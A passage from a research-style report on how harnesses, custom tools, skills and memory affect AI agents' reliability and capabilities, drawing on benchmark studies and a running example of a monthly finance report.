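The agents on both sides of these comparisons have tools, so a harness effect near zero doesn't mean that tools are unimportant. When METR found no clear difference between ReAct and Claude Code, Opus 4.5 could run commands and read the results in both. *Reasoning Is More Than the Model* describes the same gap in the research: evaluators either test models without a harness or compare models inside one fixed harness, so they don't measure what a harness adds to a given model. Donahue comes closest to measuring this, since his generic baselines include some direct prompting, but his overall figures don't separate those comparisons from the rest.

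One practical reason for the omission is that a bare model cannot attempt most of this work, as with the desktop tasks in OSWorld 2.0. On *BankerToolBench*, it would be unable to open the source documents or save the spreadsheets and slides that the grader checks.

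## Does a better harness widen what a model can do, or make it more reliable?

When a new harness raises an agent's average score, the agent may be succeeding more often at jobs it could already do, or it may be completing jobs it always failed before. Suppose an analyst needs three hours to write a monthly report and 20 minutes to check one, and rewrites every bad report from scratch. If the agent gets 60% of reports right, the analyst spends an average of 20 + 0.4 × 180 = 92 minutes on each. At 95%, the average falls to 29 minutes, and the firm might start checking only a sample. If the agent never gets a certain kind of report right, the analyst spends 200 minutes on it, 20 more than without the agent. A harness that makes the agent more reliable therefore reduces checking and rework, while one that widens what it can do lets the firm use it for new kinds of work.

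In *Elicitation or Expansion?*, Kim, Seo and colleagues (2026) use "elicitation" when a harness makes a model more reliable and "expansion" when it widens what the model can do. They tell the two apart by giving an agent up to 128 attempts at every task.

### Counting successes over many attempts

The measure they use is pass@k, the share of tasks that an agent solves at least once in *k* attempts. At one attempt, it is the ordinary success rate. To estimate it, researchers run each task *n* times, where *n* is at least *k*, and count the successes, *c*. They then calculate how often *k* runs drawn at random from the *n* would include at least one success:

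pass@k = the average over all tasks of 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*).

Here C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs from *n*, and C(*n* − *c*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs that all failed. If fewer than *k* runs failed, the second number is zero and the task counts as solved.

Suppose two harnesses each run the same two tasks ten times. Harness A solves the first task every time and the second task never, so it scores 50% however many attempts it gets. Harness B solves each task in three runs out of ten. It scores only 30% at one attempt, but at five attempts it scores

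1 − C(7, 5) / C(10, 5) = 1 − 21/252 ≈ 92%.

Harness B can do more tasks, but someone has to pick out the attempt that worked. A programmer with automatic tests can run B five times and keep the version that passes. An analyst would have to read all five reports, and might reasonably use A for the first task and do the second by hand.

A finite number of failed runs also can't prove that an agent is unable to do a task. An agent that solves a task 1% of the time has about an even chance of failing all 64 attempts, since 0.99^64 ≈ 0.53.

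### What optimising a harness changed

Kim and colleagues had a coding agent repeatedly revise a harness, chose a version by its score on validation tasks, and compared it with the original on separate test tasks. The model inside the harness stayed the same. As a reference, they also ran the original harness with either a larger model from the same family or the same model set to reason for longer.

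Three of their tests gave the model a fixed input to classify. The small model was GPT-OSS-20B and the large one was GPT-OSS-120B, both open-weight models from OpenAI.

| Test | Attempts | Small model, original harness (%) | Small model, optimised harness (%) | Large model, original harness (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis from symptoms | 1 | 82.1 | 84.7 | 85.1 |
| | 64 | 95.8 | 94.8 | 95.8 |
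| Criminal charges (LawBench) | 1 | 18.9 | 44.0 | 28.0 |
| | 64 | 53.0 | 56.0 | 60.0 |
| Chemical reactants | 1 | 6.3 | 9.6 | 16.9 |
| | 64 | 28.0 | 32.0 | 35.0 |

On LawBench, a model reads a description of a case and names the criminal charges. With the optimised harness, the small model led the large one by 16 points at one attempt. The lead reversed at 11 attempts, and by 64 the small model trailed by 4 points. The way the harnesses choose examples probably explains much of this. The original harness shows the model a new random selection of solved cases on each attempt, so a helpful selection will sometimes turn up over 64 attempts. The optimised harness looks for relevant cases each time, so it finds helpful ones more consistently, which matters most when there is only one attempt.

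With the original harness, the small model solved 53 of the 100 LawBench test cases at least once. With the optimised harness, it solved 49 of those and 7 others. Its single-attempt score rose by 25 points, and 21 of those points came from the 49 cases it could solve with either harness, so most of the improvement was in reliability.

The seven new cases still look like a small but real increase in what the model can do. They contributed 4.6 points to the one-attempt score, so the optimised harness solved them about two times in three on average. On the chemistry test the optimised harness also gained seven tasks, but it solved them less than 3% of the time, or fewer than two successes in 64 runs, which could easily be luck. Even on LawBench, the net gain of three cases disappeared when the harness prepared its store of examples once and reused it for every attempt.

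The other two tests require an agent to find things out. HotpotQA's questions require facts from more than one passage, and AppWorld requires an agent to operate simulated apps by writing code. Across all HotpotQA questions, both optimised versions of a system built on Qwen3-8B beat Qwen3-32B, a model four times larger, at one attempt, and one still led at 128. But on the hard questions, neither beat the larger model at any number of attempts. Within 128 attempts, the larger model solved 78% of the hard questions, the original small system 71%, and the optimised versions 71% to 73%.

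Those percentages correspond to 32, 29 and 29–30 of the 41 questions, so the shortfall is only two or three questions. However, it persisted when Kim and colleagues looked at all 40 harnesses from one optimisation run, and when they repeated the optimisation with more hard questions. Adding hard questions raised the one-attempt score on hard questions from 56.9% to 59.3%, almost level with the larger model, but did not increase the number the system solved in 128 attempts.

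The results on AppWorld were more favourable to better harnesses. On its hard tasks, the optimised harnesses raised the success rate within 128 attempts from 82.5% to between 88.9% and 92.1%. They therefore widened what the agent could do, but none did better than the same model with the original harness and more reasoning, which also reached 92.1%.

Kim and colleagues also had to check whether a harness helped the model answer new questions or only improved the format of its answers. On HotpotQA, the usual scoring rule marks "Marcy Playground was formed first" wrong because the reference answer is only the band's name. The larger Qwen model scored below the smaller one under that rule, so they used a more lenient rule for the comparison. Under the usual rule, a harness that only shortened answers would have seemed to make new questions solvable.

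### A page the old harness never found

One HotpotQA question depends on a page about George Litto, who produced the film *Blow Out*. The original harness searches once, then searches again with a reworded version of the question. In 128 runs it never retrieved the page, and it reported that the passages did not mention the producer. The optimised harness uses its second search to look up the name it has just found. It retrieved the page in 125 of 128 runs and answered correctly in 122.

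This is clearly expansion, because more attempts with the old harness would not have helped. In the monthly report, the equivalent of the old harness would be one that never opens the folder with the invoices. The result also suggests that a harness that only rearranges the model's input mostly makes existing abilities more reliable, whereas one that changes what the agent looks up or does can expand those abilities by giving the model facts it never had.

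Training shows a similar pattern. Earlier researchers found that reinforcement learning, in which a model practises and receives rewards for success, made models more reliable at mathematics but did not widen the set of problems they could solve given many attempts. Zhai, Yan and colleagues (2026) found that it did widen this set for agents that use tools, since the trained agent's lead over the untrained one grew with the number of attempts (*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*).

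A harness can also narrow what a model can do when the work changes. Kim and colleagues moved their optimised classification harness to three new datasets, where it scored 6 to 11 points below the original harness at 64 attempts. The optimised harness chose its instructions based on the number and length of the possible labels. For a set of banking queries, this rule selected instructions that allow several answers, as LawBench requires. When a customer who lived in the United States wanted a new card, the model gave two labels, but the test accepts only one. *Harness-Delta Attribution* (Ding, Lu and colleagues, 2026) examined 21 cases in which automatic redesign had raised scores on the practice tasks, and attributed 54% of the gain on average to such benchmark-specific shortcuts.

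### Can a model absorb its harness?

If a harness mostly helps a model use abilities it already has, developers might train the model to do without it. Gai, Block and Risteski (2026), in *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations*, tested this by recording a "teacher" model at work in a harness and training a "student" model, which had no harness, to write out the whole record.

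The first experiments used tiny models and two artificial tasks. In the Dyck task, a model writes a string of 64 brackets of four types, and each opening bracket needs a matching closing bracket in the right order. In Sokoban, it pushes a box to a target on a five-by-five grid. One harness estimates the model's chance of still finishing correctly after each step, and backs up if that chance has dropped. The other, used only for Sokoban, runs A* search, which keeps a list of positions and always explores the most promising one next.

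Students of the same size as the teacher's model never matched the teacher. More records, longer training and different record formats made little difference. Larger students did better, and the largest outperformed the backtracking teacher on both tasks. The gap with the A* search teacher shrank from 65 percentage points to 13 as the student grew, but even the largest student, with about 17 times as many parameters as the teacher's model, still did worse.

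A simpler harness was easier to learn. When the harness only deleted the last four brackets after a mistake and let the model try again, a student of the same size matched its teacher on familiar kinds of strings. Longer reasoning also helped. On 20-step arithmetic problems, a model working alone matched the harness once its training covered at least 19 of the steps. That harness had an unusual advantage because it used a perfect checker for each step.

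Gai and colleagues also prove a theorem about why absorption can fail. A table of direct flights between cities illustrates the problem. To tell whether there is a direct flight from one city to another, a model needs to look up a single entry. To tell whether a traveller can get from city *s* to city *t* with any number of changes, it has to combine many entries. A harness can do this with breadth-first search. It keeps a list of cities already reached, queries the model about direct flights from each of them, and adds new cities until it finds no more. With *N* cities, it needs at most *N*² queries and memory proportional to *N*.

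A student has to answer the same question from the whole table. The proof that it cannot always do so has three steps.

1. A transformer, the kind of network inside a language model, has a fixed number of layers. Under standard assumptions about size and numerical precision, everything it can compute in one pass belongs to a class called TC⁰, which covers circuits whose depth stays the same as the input grows.
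2. A short stretch of written reasoning doesn't help. If the reasoning has *c* log₂ *n* symbols for an input of length *n*, and each symbol comes from an alphabet of size *a*, there are only *a*^(*c* log₂ *n*) = *n*^(*c* log₂ *a*) possible texts. A circuit can check them all side by side without becoming much deeper, so the student is still in TC⁰.
3. The route problem is among the hardest in a class called NL. If a student could solve every case, then all of NL would lie inside TC⁰, which most complexity theorists think is false.

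The theorem therefore rests on a widely held but unproved conjecture. It also applies only to very short reasoning. For 1,000 cities, the table has a million entries, and log₂ of a million is about 20. Current reasoning models can write many thousands of tokens, and a model that reasons for long enough can carry out the search in its own text. The theorem explains why a quick answer can't always replace a search, but it doesn't limit how much of the harness's work a reasoning model could take over.

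Gai and colleagues found a similar gap with a real language model, Qwen3-1.7B, in a harness that writes many solutions to a competition problem and merges them in stages. With 85 calls, the harnessed model solved 43.6% of problems, while student models of the same size levelled off near 36%. A 4B student passed the harnessed teacher in their comparison of model sizes, but a 4B model is normally better at mathematics already, so this doesn't show that the student learned the merging procedure.

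Zhao, Ma and Zhang (2026), in *Training with Harnesses*, report that a same-size student did match its harness. They trained Qwen3-8B to reproduce what it would write with a harness that first plans a solution and then carries it out. Afterwards the model solved 69.5% of competition problems within eight attempts on its own, and 69.1% with the harness reattached. This student had an advantage that Gai's students lacked, because the planner could see the correct solutions during training. The harness was also simple, with one call to plan and one to solve. Ordinary reinforcement learning without a harness reached 66.6%, so the harness added only about three points. The two studies are compatible if a model can absorb a short procedure but needs more capacity or longer reasoning to absorb a large search.

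### Which parts developers have removed

Newer models have made some harness features unnecessary. According to Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to stop work early as it approached its context limit. To work around this, developers cleared the context and started a fresh agent with written handover notes. Claude Opus 4.5 no longer stopped early, so the resets weren't needed.

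An engineer at Anthropic later removed components one at a time from a harness for building whole applications. Opus 4.5 had needed its work divided into short stages, but Opus 4.6 worked coherently for over two hours without this. The engineer kept the planner because the model built fewer features without it. The engineer also kept a separate evaluator that clicked through the finished program. In a music application, it found that the record button switched on and off but captured no sound. The engineer concluded that an evaluator helps when a task is beyond what the model does reliably alone, and is otherwise a needless expense.

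This is one engineer's judgement of a few builds. It also doesn't show that training taught the model to do what the harness did, since a more capable model might need less help anyway. Guo and colleagues collected scores on the coding test SWE-bench that fit the same trend. The scores differed by 20 points between harnesses for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but by only 4 for Claude Opus 4 and 4.5. This is weak support, because the scores come from different sources and the 4-point figure mixes two models.

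Zhao and colleagues distinguish a harness's reasoning procedures, which a model can absorb, from its live access to the outside world, which has to stay in the harness. Training could teach a model to check that a report's causes add up, but it couldn't teach it the contents of next month's invoices.

### From small models to frontier agents

Kim and colleagues used models far weaker than the best current agents, and studies that include stronger models disagree about which models gain most from a better harness. In *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit*, Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that mid-strength models gained most. On a set of software repair tasks, an updated harness added 19.3 points to Qwen3-235B's score, but only 4.4 to the weaker Qwen3-32B's and 2.6 to Claude Opus 4.6's. Qwen3-32B often failed to open the written procedures in its harness, while Opus 4.6 had less room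 to improve.

Xu (2026), in *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer*, found the reverse within two model families. The stronger models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3, each gained about 5 points on new tasks from a harness they had written themselves. Of the weaker models, GLM-5.3-Flash gained less than 2 points and GPT-5.6 Luna ended below its starting point. In Xu's experiment a weak model had to design the harness as well as use it, which may explain part of the difference. Both studies measure only average success, so we can't tell from either whether a harness lets a model do new tasks or makes it more reliable at tasks it could already do.

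*Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) provides the most relevant evidence for frontier agents. On command-line tasks that weren't used to revise the harness, the revised version added 1.2 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and nothing for GPT-5.4. The gains were much larger on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 43.3 with a fixed harness and 77.5 when it could revise its notes, procedures and tools as it played, with the same limit on moves. On one game, GPT-5.6 Terra's score rose from 11.8 to 100. The score rewards efficient play as well as completion, so not all of the gain reflects new abilities, but Wang and colleagues report that the tools let agents solve some games that no other setup had solved.

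The exact figures for small models, such as the reversal at 11 attempts, probably don't apply to frontier models. The distinction between reorganising an input and reaching new information probably still does, because it doesn't depend on model size. A frontier model also can't answer from a page it never retrieves. In office work, access to the right records would therefore be more likely to widen what an agent can do than further changes to its instructions.

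Buyers face a different choice, however. A firm that uses a small model can often get more hard tasks done by switching to a larger one, as Kim and colleagues found. If the firm already uses the strongest available model, it doesn't have that option, but it can pay for more reasoning or more attempts, wait for the next release, or improve the harness.

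## What do agents gain from custom tools, including tools they build themselves?

Custom tools built for a firm's own work can greatly improve a general agent's performance. In a test of 18 combinations of model and harness, procedures written by people raised success rates by an average of 17 percentage points. Agents can also write their own tools, but the results are much less consistent and depend heavily on whether the agent can reliably check whether a tool works.

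### How an agent makes a tool

For the monthly report, an agent has to match thousands of ledger entries to budget lines every month. It can turn this work into a tool in five steps:

1. It notices the repetition, usually by reading records of earlier runs.
2. It writes a program or a page of instructions, with inputs for whatever changes, such as the month.
3. It tests the result on cases with known answers, such as the August and September reports that the finance director has already accepted.
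4. It stores the tool with a short description of what it does and when to use it.
5. In a later session, it finds the description, opens the tool and runs it.

Most of this procedure comes from two research projects from May 2023. In *Voyager*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023) built an agent that plays Minecraft by writing programs. GPT-4 wrote a program for a task such as crafting a stone shovel, read the game's responses and error messages, and revised the program for up to four rounds. The agent stored the program only if a second copy of GPT-4 judged the task complete. For each new task, the agent retrieved the five stored programs whose descriptions fitted best.

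The researchers then moved the agent to a new world with an empty inventory and set it four new tasks. With its library, it succeeded in all 12 attempts and averaged 18 to 21 rounds, depending on the task. Without the library, it succeeded in 11 and averaged 26 to 36 rounds, so the library mostly saved time. A different agent, AutoGPT, failed all 12 attempts without the library and succeeded in four with it.

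In *Large Language Models as Tool Makers*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 write a Python function from three worked examples, test it on three more, and package it with instructions. GPT-3.5 Turbo, which cost less than a fifteenth as much per call, then used the function. When the task was to find a meeting time that suits everyone, the function raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy from 18.9% to 100%, while GPT-4 reasoning without it reached 55.6%. One function could solve every case because each required finding where free periods overlap. GPT-3.5 Turbo could not have made the tool itself. On three of the six tasks, it failed in all five attempts, often because its functions worked only on the examples it had seen.

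### When a tool pays for itself

A tool is worth building if

*N* × *s* > *B* + *T* + *U*,

where *N* is the number of times the agent will use it, *s* is the saving per use, and *B*, *T* and *U* are the costs of building, testing and upkeep. Suppose a script for the monthly report saves the analyst 15 minutes of checking each month, or 180 minutes a year. The agent writes it for a few dollars. The analyst spends 90 minutes testing it on old reports and another hour repairing it when the firm renumbers its accounts. The script saves 30 minutes in its first year, but a second renumbering would turn that into a loss of 30 minutes.

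A tool needs fewer repeated tasks to pay for itself when a cheap model can use it in place of an expensive one. Suppose a call to the large model costs *C*, a call to the small one costs *c*, and making the tool takes *k* calls to the large model. If each task takes one call, *n* tasks cost *nC* without the tool and *kC* + *nc* with it, so the tool is cheaper once *n* > *kC* / (*C* − *c*). At the prices Cai and colleagues paid, a tool that took ten calls to make would pay for itself by the eleventh task.

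Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Better Harnesses, Smaller Models*, measured these costs on seven business tasks, including auditing attendance records, approving equipment budgets and watching stock levels. An agent built on Gemini 3.1 Pro studied a small model's failed runs and revised its harness, spending up to $20 per search. The revisions raised the average accuracy of the best small model, Gemma 4 26B, from 31.4% to 80.2%, at 7 cents per task. Gemini 3.1 Pro in a general harness reached 89.7% at $1.74 per task. On average, the savings from using the small model covered the $20 search budget after 13 runs.

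The average hides large differences between tasks. On budget approval, Gemma with its custom harness did as well as Gemini (98.3% against 97.3%), but it saved only 20 cents per run, so the firm would need about 100 runs to recover the $20 cost of one search. Yang and colleagues ran every search three times and kept the best harness, which raises the figure to about 300 runs. The search also used 40 budget requests with known answers, which someone would have to supply. When the firm switches to another small model, it has to search again, because the models fail in different ways.

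Extra failures can easily cost more than an agent saves on computing. Averaged over the seven tasks, the Gemma agent saved $1.66 per task but failed about 9.5 more tasks in every hundred. If fixing each extra failure costs more than about $17.50, the Gemma agent costs more overall. That amount might cover half an hour of an analyst's time.

### Why uniform work gains more

The custom harness for budget approval contained a fixed plan, a shorter list of tools, and a small program that blocked the model from sending the same message to the same person twice. For anomaly detection, which involves finding unusual readings in sensor data, the new harness cut more than 40 tools to seven, added a simpler database query tool, and gave the model the naming convention for the database's tables. Gemma's accuracy on this task rose from 5.0% to 99.4%. A gain that large suggests the model could already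 do the analysis but kept getting stuck on details of this one system.

Such details help only if they come up again. Yang and colleagues measured how much the sequence of tool calls varied within each task, and found that accuracy with the custom harness was lower on more varied tasks (a rank correlation of −0.96 across the seven tasks). Varied tasks may be harder anyway, so they also ran a controlled test in which they changed the number of different workflows in two of the tasks. Average accuracy fell from 89.1% on the most uniform versions to 68.0% on the most varied.

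When work is uniform enough, an agent can move most of its decisions into code. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Grow the Harness, Not the Context*, started with a program that had a model and some tools but no strategy for using them. The program attempted 200 training tasks. After each batch of failures, a stronger model traced which functions had run and rewrote only those, adding new ones where needed. The stronger model put routine steps such as parsing, error recovery and stopping into code, and left interpreting text to the program's model.

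On 50 new tasks in simulated websites, the finished program succeeded about 45% of the time with each of three models, even though the largest had 30 times as many parameters as the smallest. An ordinary tool-calling loop succeeded 30.0% of the time with the largest model and 6.7% with the smallest. With the middle-sized model, the program averaged fewer than two model calls per task. Since changing the model made almost no difference, the code probably handled most of each task, as in conventional office automation. Such a program is cheap to run and predictable, but it is unlikely to improve much when a better model comes out.

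The program also cut running costs by 74% to 99% compared with the tool-calling loop, excluding the cost of building the program. With the largest model, it saved about 12 cents per research question. If building it had cost $100, it would have had to answer about 860 questions to recover that cost.

### Agents that redesign a whole harness

An agent can also search for a better harness without starting from a particular repeated operation. In *Meta-Harness*, Lee, Nair and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code a folder containing the code, scores and full run records of every harness tried so far. Claude Code chose which files to read, proposed new harnesses, and added their results to the folder. A typical search tested about 60 harnesses.

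The run records were essential. On a set of classification problems, the median harness scored 50.0% when the agent could read them, but 34.6% when it saw only code and scores. Adding summaries of the runs barely helped. Yang and colleagues similarly found that their optimiser worked better with raw records than with tidied ones. A firm that wants an agent to improve its own tools therefore needs to keep detailed logs, not just a count of successes.

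The harness that Lee and colleagues selected averaged 48.6% on new cases from the three classification datasets used in the search, compared with 40.9% for the best hand-designed harness. Most of the gain came from the legal dataset. On nine datasets not used in the search, the lead shrank to 2.9 points (73.1% against 70.2%). In a separate experiment, an agent designed a method for looking up similar solved problems in olympiad mathematics. The method raised accuracy by an average of 4.7 points over no lookup, but by only 1.3 points over a standard keyword search.

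*Evo-Bench* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, August 2026) tests this ability on tasks closer to office work. It gave nine models up to 48 hours to improve a simple harness, a loop that could only run shell commands. The models could test their changes on 160 practice tasks, and the researchers then scored each final harness on 448 others. The same model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, did the tasks in every harness, so apart from chance, differences in score came from the harness. The table compares the harness written by the best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, with the starting loop and with a set of harnesses that people built for each kind of work.

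| Kind of task | Starting loop | Harness by GPT-5.6 Sol | Harnesses by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search and hard questions | 11.7 | 44.5 | 46.7 |
| Office work | 38.4 | 41.6 | 43.9 |
| General agent tasks | 48.4 | 59.4 | 56.3 |
| Overall | 29.7 | 46.3 | 47.5 |

The model came impressively close to matching human engineers overall, but much of the improvement came from search, where it added web search and page-reading tools, which commercial agents already have. In office work, no model gained more than 3.3 points, and two made the harness slightly worse. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote sensible procedures, such as recording the file, page and cell behind each figure and reopening finished documents to inspect them, but its final checker passed everything.

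Even these gains may be overstated, because Huang and colleagues chose tasks on which better harnesses had scored higher. They also ran each experiment only once. The office result also depended on which model did the work. With the weaker Qwen3.6-35B, a redesigned harness raised the office score from 14.2 to 34.0. This agrees with Yang and colleagues' results for small models, and suggests that a firm already using a strong model has less to gain from automatic redesign.

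Searches cost from less than $1 to more than $500 each. GLM-5.2 reached an overall score of 43.5 for under $40, so most of the improvement was fairly cheap. *HarnessOpt-Bench* (2026) also compared successive releases of the models that do the redesigning and found that newer ones generally produced larger improvements.

### Procedures written by people and by agents

Firms usually write down their practices for agents as skills, which are folders containing a file of instructions and, if needed, scripts, templates and reference documents. Anthropic introduced the format in October 2025. The harness first shows the agent only a short description of each skill, and the agent opens the full skill if it seems relevant. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) counted about two million skills in public collections by spring 2026. Business was the second-largest category in the marketplaces,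 at 17% of labels. Half of the instruction files were shorter than about 1,200 tokens, or roughly two pages.

*SkillsBench* measures what these files add. Its 87 tasks come from eight fields, and most would take a specialist one to four hours. Each task comes with skills that people wrote for that kind of problem. Automatic checks and human reviewers rejected skills that gave away the answer. Across the 18 combinations of model and harness, skills raised the average success rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. Every combination improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 percentage points. Office tasks rose from 40.5% to 53.0% and finance tasks from 19.1% to 33.3%, though these groups contain only 14 and nine tasks.

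For three of the combinations, the researchers also had the agent write its own skills before attempting each task.

| Harness and model | No skills (%) | Skills by the agent (%) | Skills by people (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | 43.0 | 34.9 | 61.2 |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 46.8 | 35.5 | 66.5 |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.0 | 24.5 | 60.8 |

The agents did worse with their own skills than with none. Sometimes the agent never opened the skills it had written, sometimes it wrote skills instead of working on the task, and sometimes the skills presented errors as fact. The average loss was much smaller, 1.3 points, on an earlier version of the benchmark, according to *SoK* (2026), a survey of agent skills. *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) points out that the benchmark's tasks changed between versions, so the scores aren't comparable and don't show that agents have become worse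 at creating skills.

The comparison also puts agents at a disadvantage, because they had to write their advice before trying the task, while the human authors drew on earlier experience of the field. The Minecraft agent, by contrast, saved a program only after it had worked. The benchmark therefore shows that agents write poor instructions for work they haven't done yet, but it provides little evidence about what they could write afterwards.

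The 17-point gain from human-written skills probably overstates what an average firm would see, because the reviewers dropped tasks on which skills made no measurable difference. Software teams often keep a file of project conventions for agents to read, and *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026) found that files written by developers improved success by only 2.4% on average, which could be chance, and raised costs by up to 19%. Files written by a model slightly lowered success. The difference between the two kinds of file was statistically significant, so human authors had an advantage here too, though a much smaller one.

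One likely reason for the smaller gain is that a coding agent can learn a project's conventions by reading the code. The best skills contain information an agent can't easily work out. Li, Liu and colleagues examined the ten tasks that improved most and found that their skills included scripts with tested default settings, quirks of particular data sources, and exact requirements for the output file. For the monthly report, it would help to include that one supplier's invoices arrive as scanned images and that the finance director's template needs amounts in thousands. An explanation of budget variance would only take up space. Short and medium-length skills added 19.0 and 21.5 points, while the most comprehensive ones added 0.7.

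### How custom tools go wrong

The most common problem with automatic redesign is that a tool works well only on the cases used to build it. In their best-known result, Lee and colleagues reported that their harness solved 76.4% of the command-line tasks in TerminalBench-2 with Claude Opus 4.6, just ahead of a strong hand-built harness at 74.7%. They used the same 89 tasks to search for the harness and to test it. They checked the code for task-specific text, but this can't catch a general-looking rule that happens to suit those tasks.

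Wang and colleagues found that harness evolution brought two frontier models almost no gain on new command-line tasks. The smaller GPT-5.4 mini's score fell by 1.4 points, leaving the average for the three models unchanged. The researchers also compared redesigning the harness with retrying the tasks. When tests could identify a successful attempt, five rounds of redesign solved 79.0% of tasks, five independent attempts solved 82.0%, and five successive revisions of the answer solved 87.1%. For a single batch of work that comes with good tests, a firm would do better to pay for more attempts than for a new harness.

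Other studies have found gains that carry over to new tasks. In *Raven* (2026), a redesigned harness improved a 27-billion-parameter model on unseen tasks from all seven benchmarks tried. *HarnessCompass* (2026) accepts a change only if it doesn't depend on a particular task. After a search on 50 tasks, its harness solved 60.4% of 450 others, compared with 54.7% for the method that Wang and colleagues tested. Xu drew each practice batch from five benchmarks, so a change had to work for several kinds of task. Poor transfer therefore seems to be partly a fault of the search method, and developers can reduce it.

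A tool can also be worse than the plain code an agent would have written without it. In *SkillsBench*, agents did worse on 13 of the 87 tasks when they were given human-written skills. Some skills prescribed a heavy procedure for a simple problem, some replaced a better approach the model would have chosen itself, and some pointed the model to specialist software it couldn't debug. Even a correct tool can fail if the agent gives it the wrong input. GPT-4 sometimes closed a sequence of brackets itself before passing it to a stored function meant to complete it, and so scored lower than GPT-3.5 Turbo with the same function.

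Stored errors do more damage than ordinary ones because later work builds on them. Li, Li and colleagues normally undid any series of changes that lowered success on a separate set of 50 tasks. Without this check, success on those tasks rose to 30% and then fell to 16%, as repairs for new failures broke things that had worked before. In *Evo-Bench*, one redesign by Qwen3.7-Max raised GLM-5.2's overall score, with gains on search and office work, but cut its score on general tasks from 73.4 to 46.9.

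As a collection of tools grows, agents have more trouble finding the right one. The agents in *SkillsBench* usually opened the relevant skills, but each task came with only a few. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) tested agents under increasingly realistic conditions. It first told them which skills to load, then let them decide, and finally made them search a collection of 34,000. Success dropped substantially as the conditions became more realistic, even though the right skills were always available. A small set with clear descriptions is probably more useful to a firm than a large library.

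### Starting an unfamiliar job

An agent that joins a new firm has no tools made for the job, and its general knowledge doesn't include the firm's account codes. The closest experiments to this situation use games whose rules the agent doesn't know. Wang and colleagues let agents revise their harness, including its tools, procedures and notes, while playing the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles. Tools and procedures accounted for 18 of the 34 points that Claude Opus 4.8 gained and 12 of the 17 that GPT-5.6 Terra gained. Revised notes accounted for the rest. On five longer games, including simulations of a theme park and a transport company, revising the harness during 12 hours of play raised Opus 4.8's score by 6.4 points and GPT-5.4's by 3.9.

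These agents succeeded where the agents in *SkillsBench* failed, probably because they wrote their tools while playing and could see the effects at once. Offices rarely provide such quick feedback. The finance director may comment on a report once a month, and only on the mistakes she notices. Without reliable feedback, redesign can make performance worse. When GPT-5.4 had to revise its harness for command-line tasks using only its own judgement, its success rate fell from 75.3% to 69.7%.

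A firm can supply some of the missing feedback from its archive. If the firm has twelve old reports with their ledgers and invoices, the agent can build its script from eight and test it on the other four. The test reports should include an unusual month, such as one with a revised budget, because a script tested only on ordinary months will fail in the same place every time. It also makes sense for the agent to complete a report or two before it writes any procedure, and for the analyst to add what the archive doesn't contain, such as which differences the director ignores.

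Some jobs have no archive of similar past work, because the work is new or each project differs from the last, as is often the case for consultants and freelancers. An agent can still write small tools for these projects, but it has little to test them on and may never reuse them. Custom tools will therefore probably help first with the recurring parts of a job, while people keep handling one-off requests for longer.

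## What do memory and persistent resources add?

An employee preparing the monthly report would remember that marketing has postponed a hire and that a supplier still hasn't answered last week's query about a double bill. A script for the report contains the steps for matching a ledger to a budget, but not these facts. An agent has to store them outside the model and retrieve them when they're needed. In experiments from 2026, this improved agents' work modestly, and in the most careful comparison the simplest memory method worked better than the more elaborate ones.

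### How a fixed model carries anything forward

Training sets a model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, and in most agents the weights then stay fixed, however long the agent works. The benchmark *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) puts this in a formula. If θ stands for the weights, *s* for everything the harness has stored, *e* for new experience and *U* for the procedure that learns from it, then a learner that can change in every way follows

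(θ₁, *s*₁) = *U*(θ₀, *s*₀, *e*₀).

With fixed weights, θ₁ = θ₀. Whatever the agent learns on the job has to go into *s*, which can take several forms.

| Where the agent keeps it | In the monthly report | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Context window | The conversation and tool results so far | Everything, once the session ends |
| Compacted summary | One page in place of a morning's work | Details and reasons that the summary leaves out |
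| Notes and files | "Director ignores differences below $5,000" | Anything the agent didn't think worth writing down |
| Searchable store | Thousands of short facts, of which a program fetches a few | Facts that the search doesn't match to the task |
| Accounts and running machines | An unpaid invoice, a half-finished draft, a scheduled job | The reason why things are in that state |

The model reads only the context window, so anything stored elsewhere has to be brought into it before it can affect the work. Accounts and machines have an advantage over other stored resources because they can hold information the agent didn't record. For example, an accounting system lists an invoice as unpaid whether or not the agent made a note of it.

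Repeated summaries lose more than a single one. Suppose a harness condenses the history every half hour, and each summary has a 95% chance of keeping the reason for a particular decision. After 16 summaries, or one eight-hour working day, the chance that the reason survives is 0.95^16 ≈ 0.44. Writing the reason to a file straight away avoids the problem, but only if the agent recognises then that someone will need it. Some designs try to do without the separate file. *Use and Disuse* (2026), for example, describes Hippocam, an agent that has no memory bank and instead keeps reorganising and condensing its own history.

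*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) names four points at which a memory can fail: preservation, access, utilisation and effect. The note about the $5,000 threshold has to survive, the agent has to find it in November, the model has to apply it while drafting, and the report has to be better as a result. Answering a question about the threshold shows only that the note survived and the agent found it. This may explain why memory systems designed around chat histories transfer poorly to coding and web navigation, as Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *MemGym*.

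### The case that stored text isn't enough

In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (June 2025), the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel argued that such methods can't make a model into an employee. He wrote that he had spent more than a hundred hours building small tools around language models to tidy transcripts, pick out clips and help write essays. He rated the models five out of ten at these tasks, but he was more bothered that they didn't improve. His human editors had become very good by noticing small things, working out what his audience liked and correcting their own habits, and he had no way to give a model that kind of experience.

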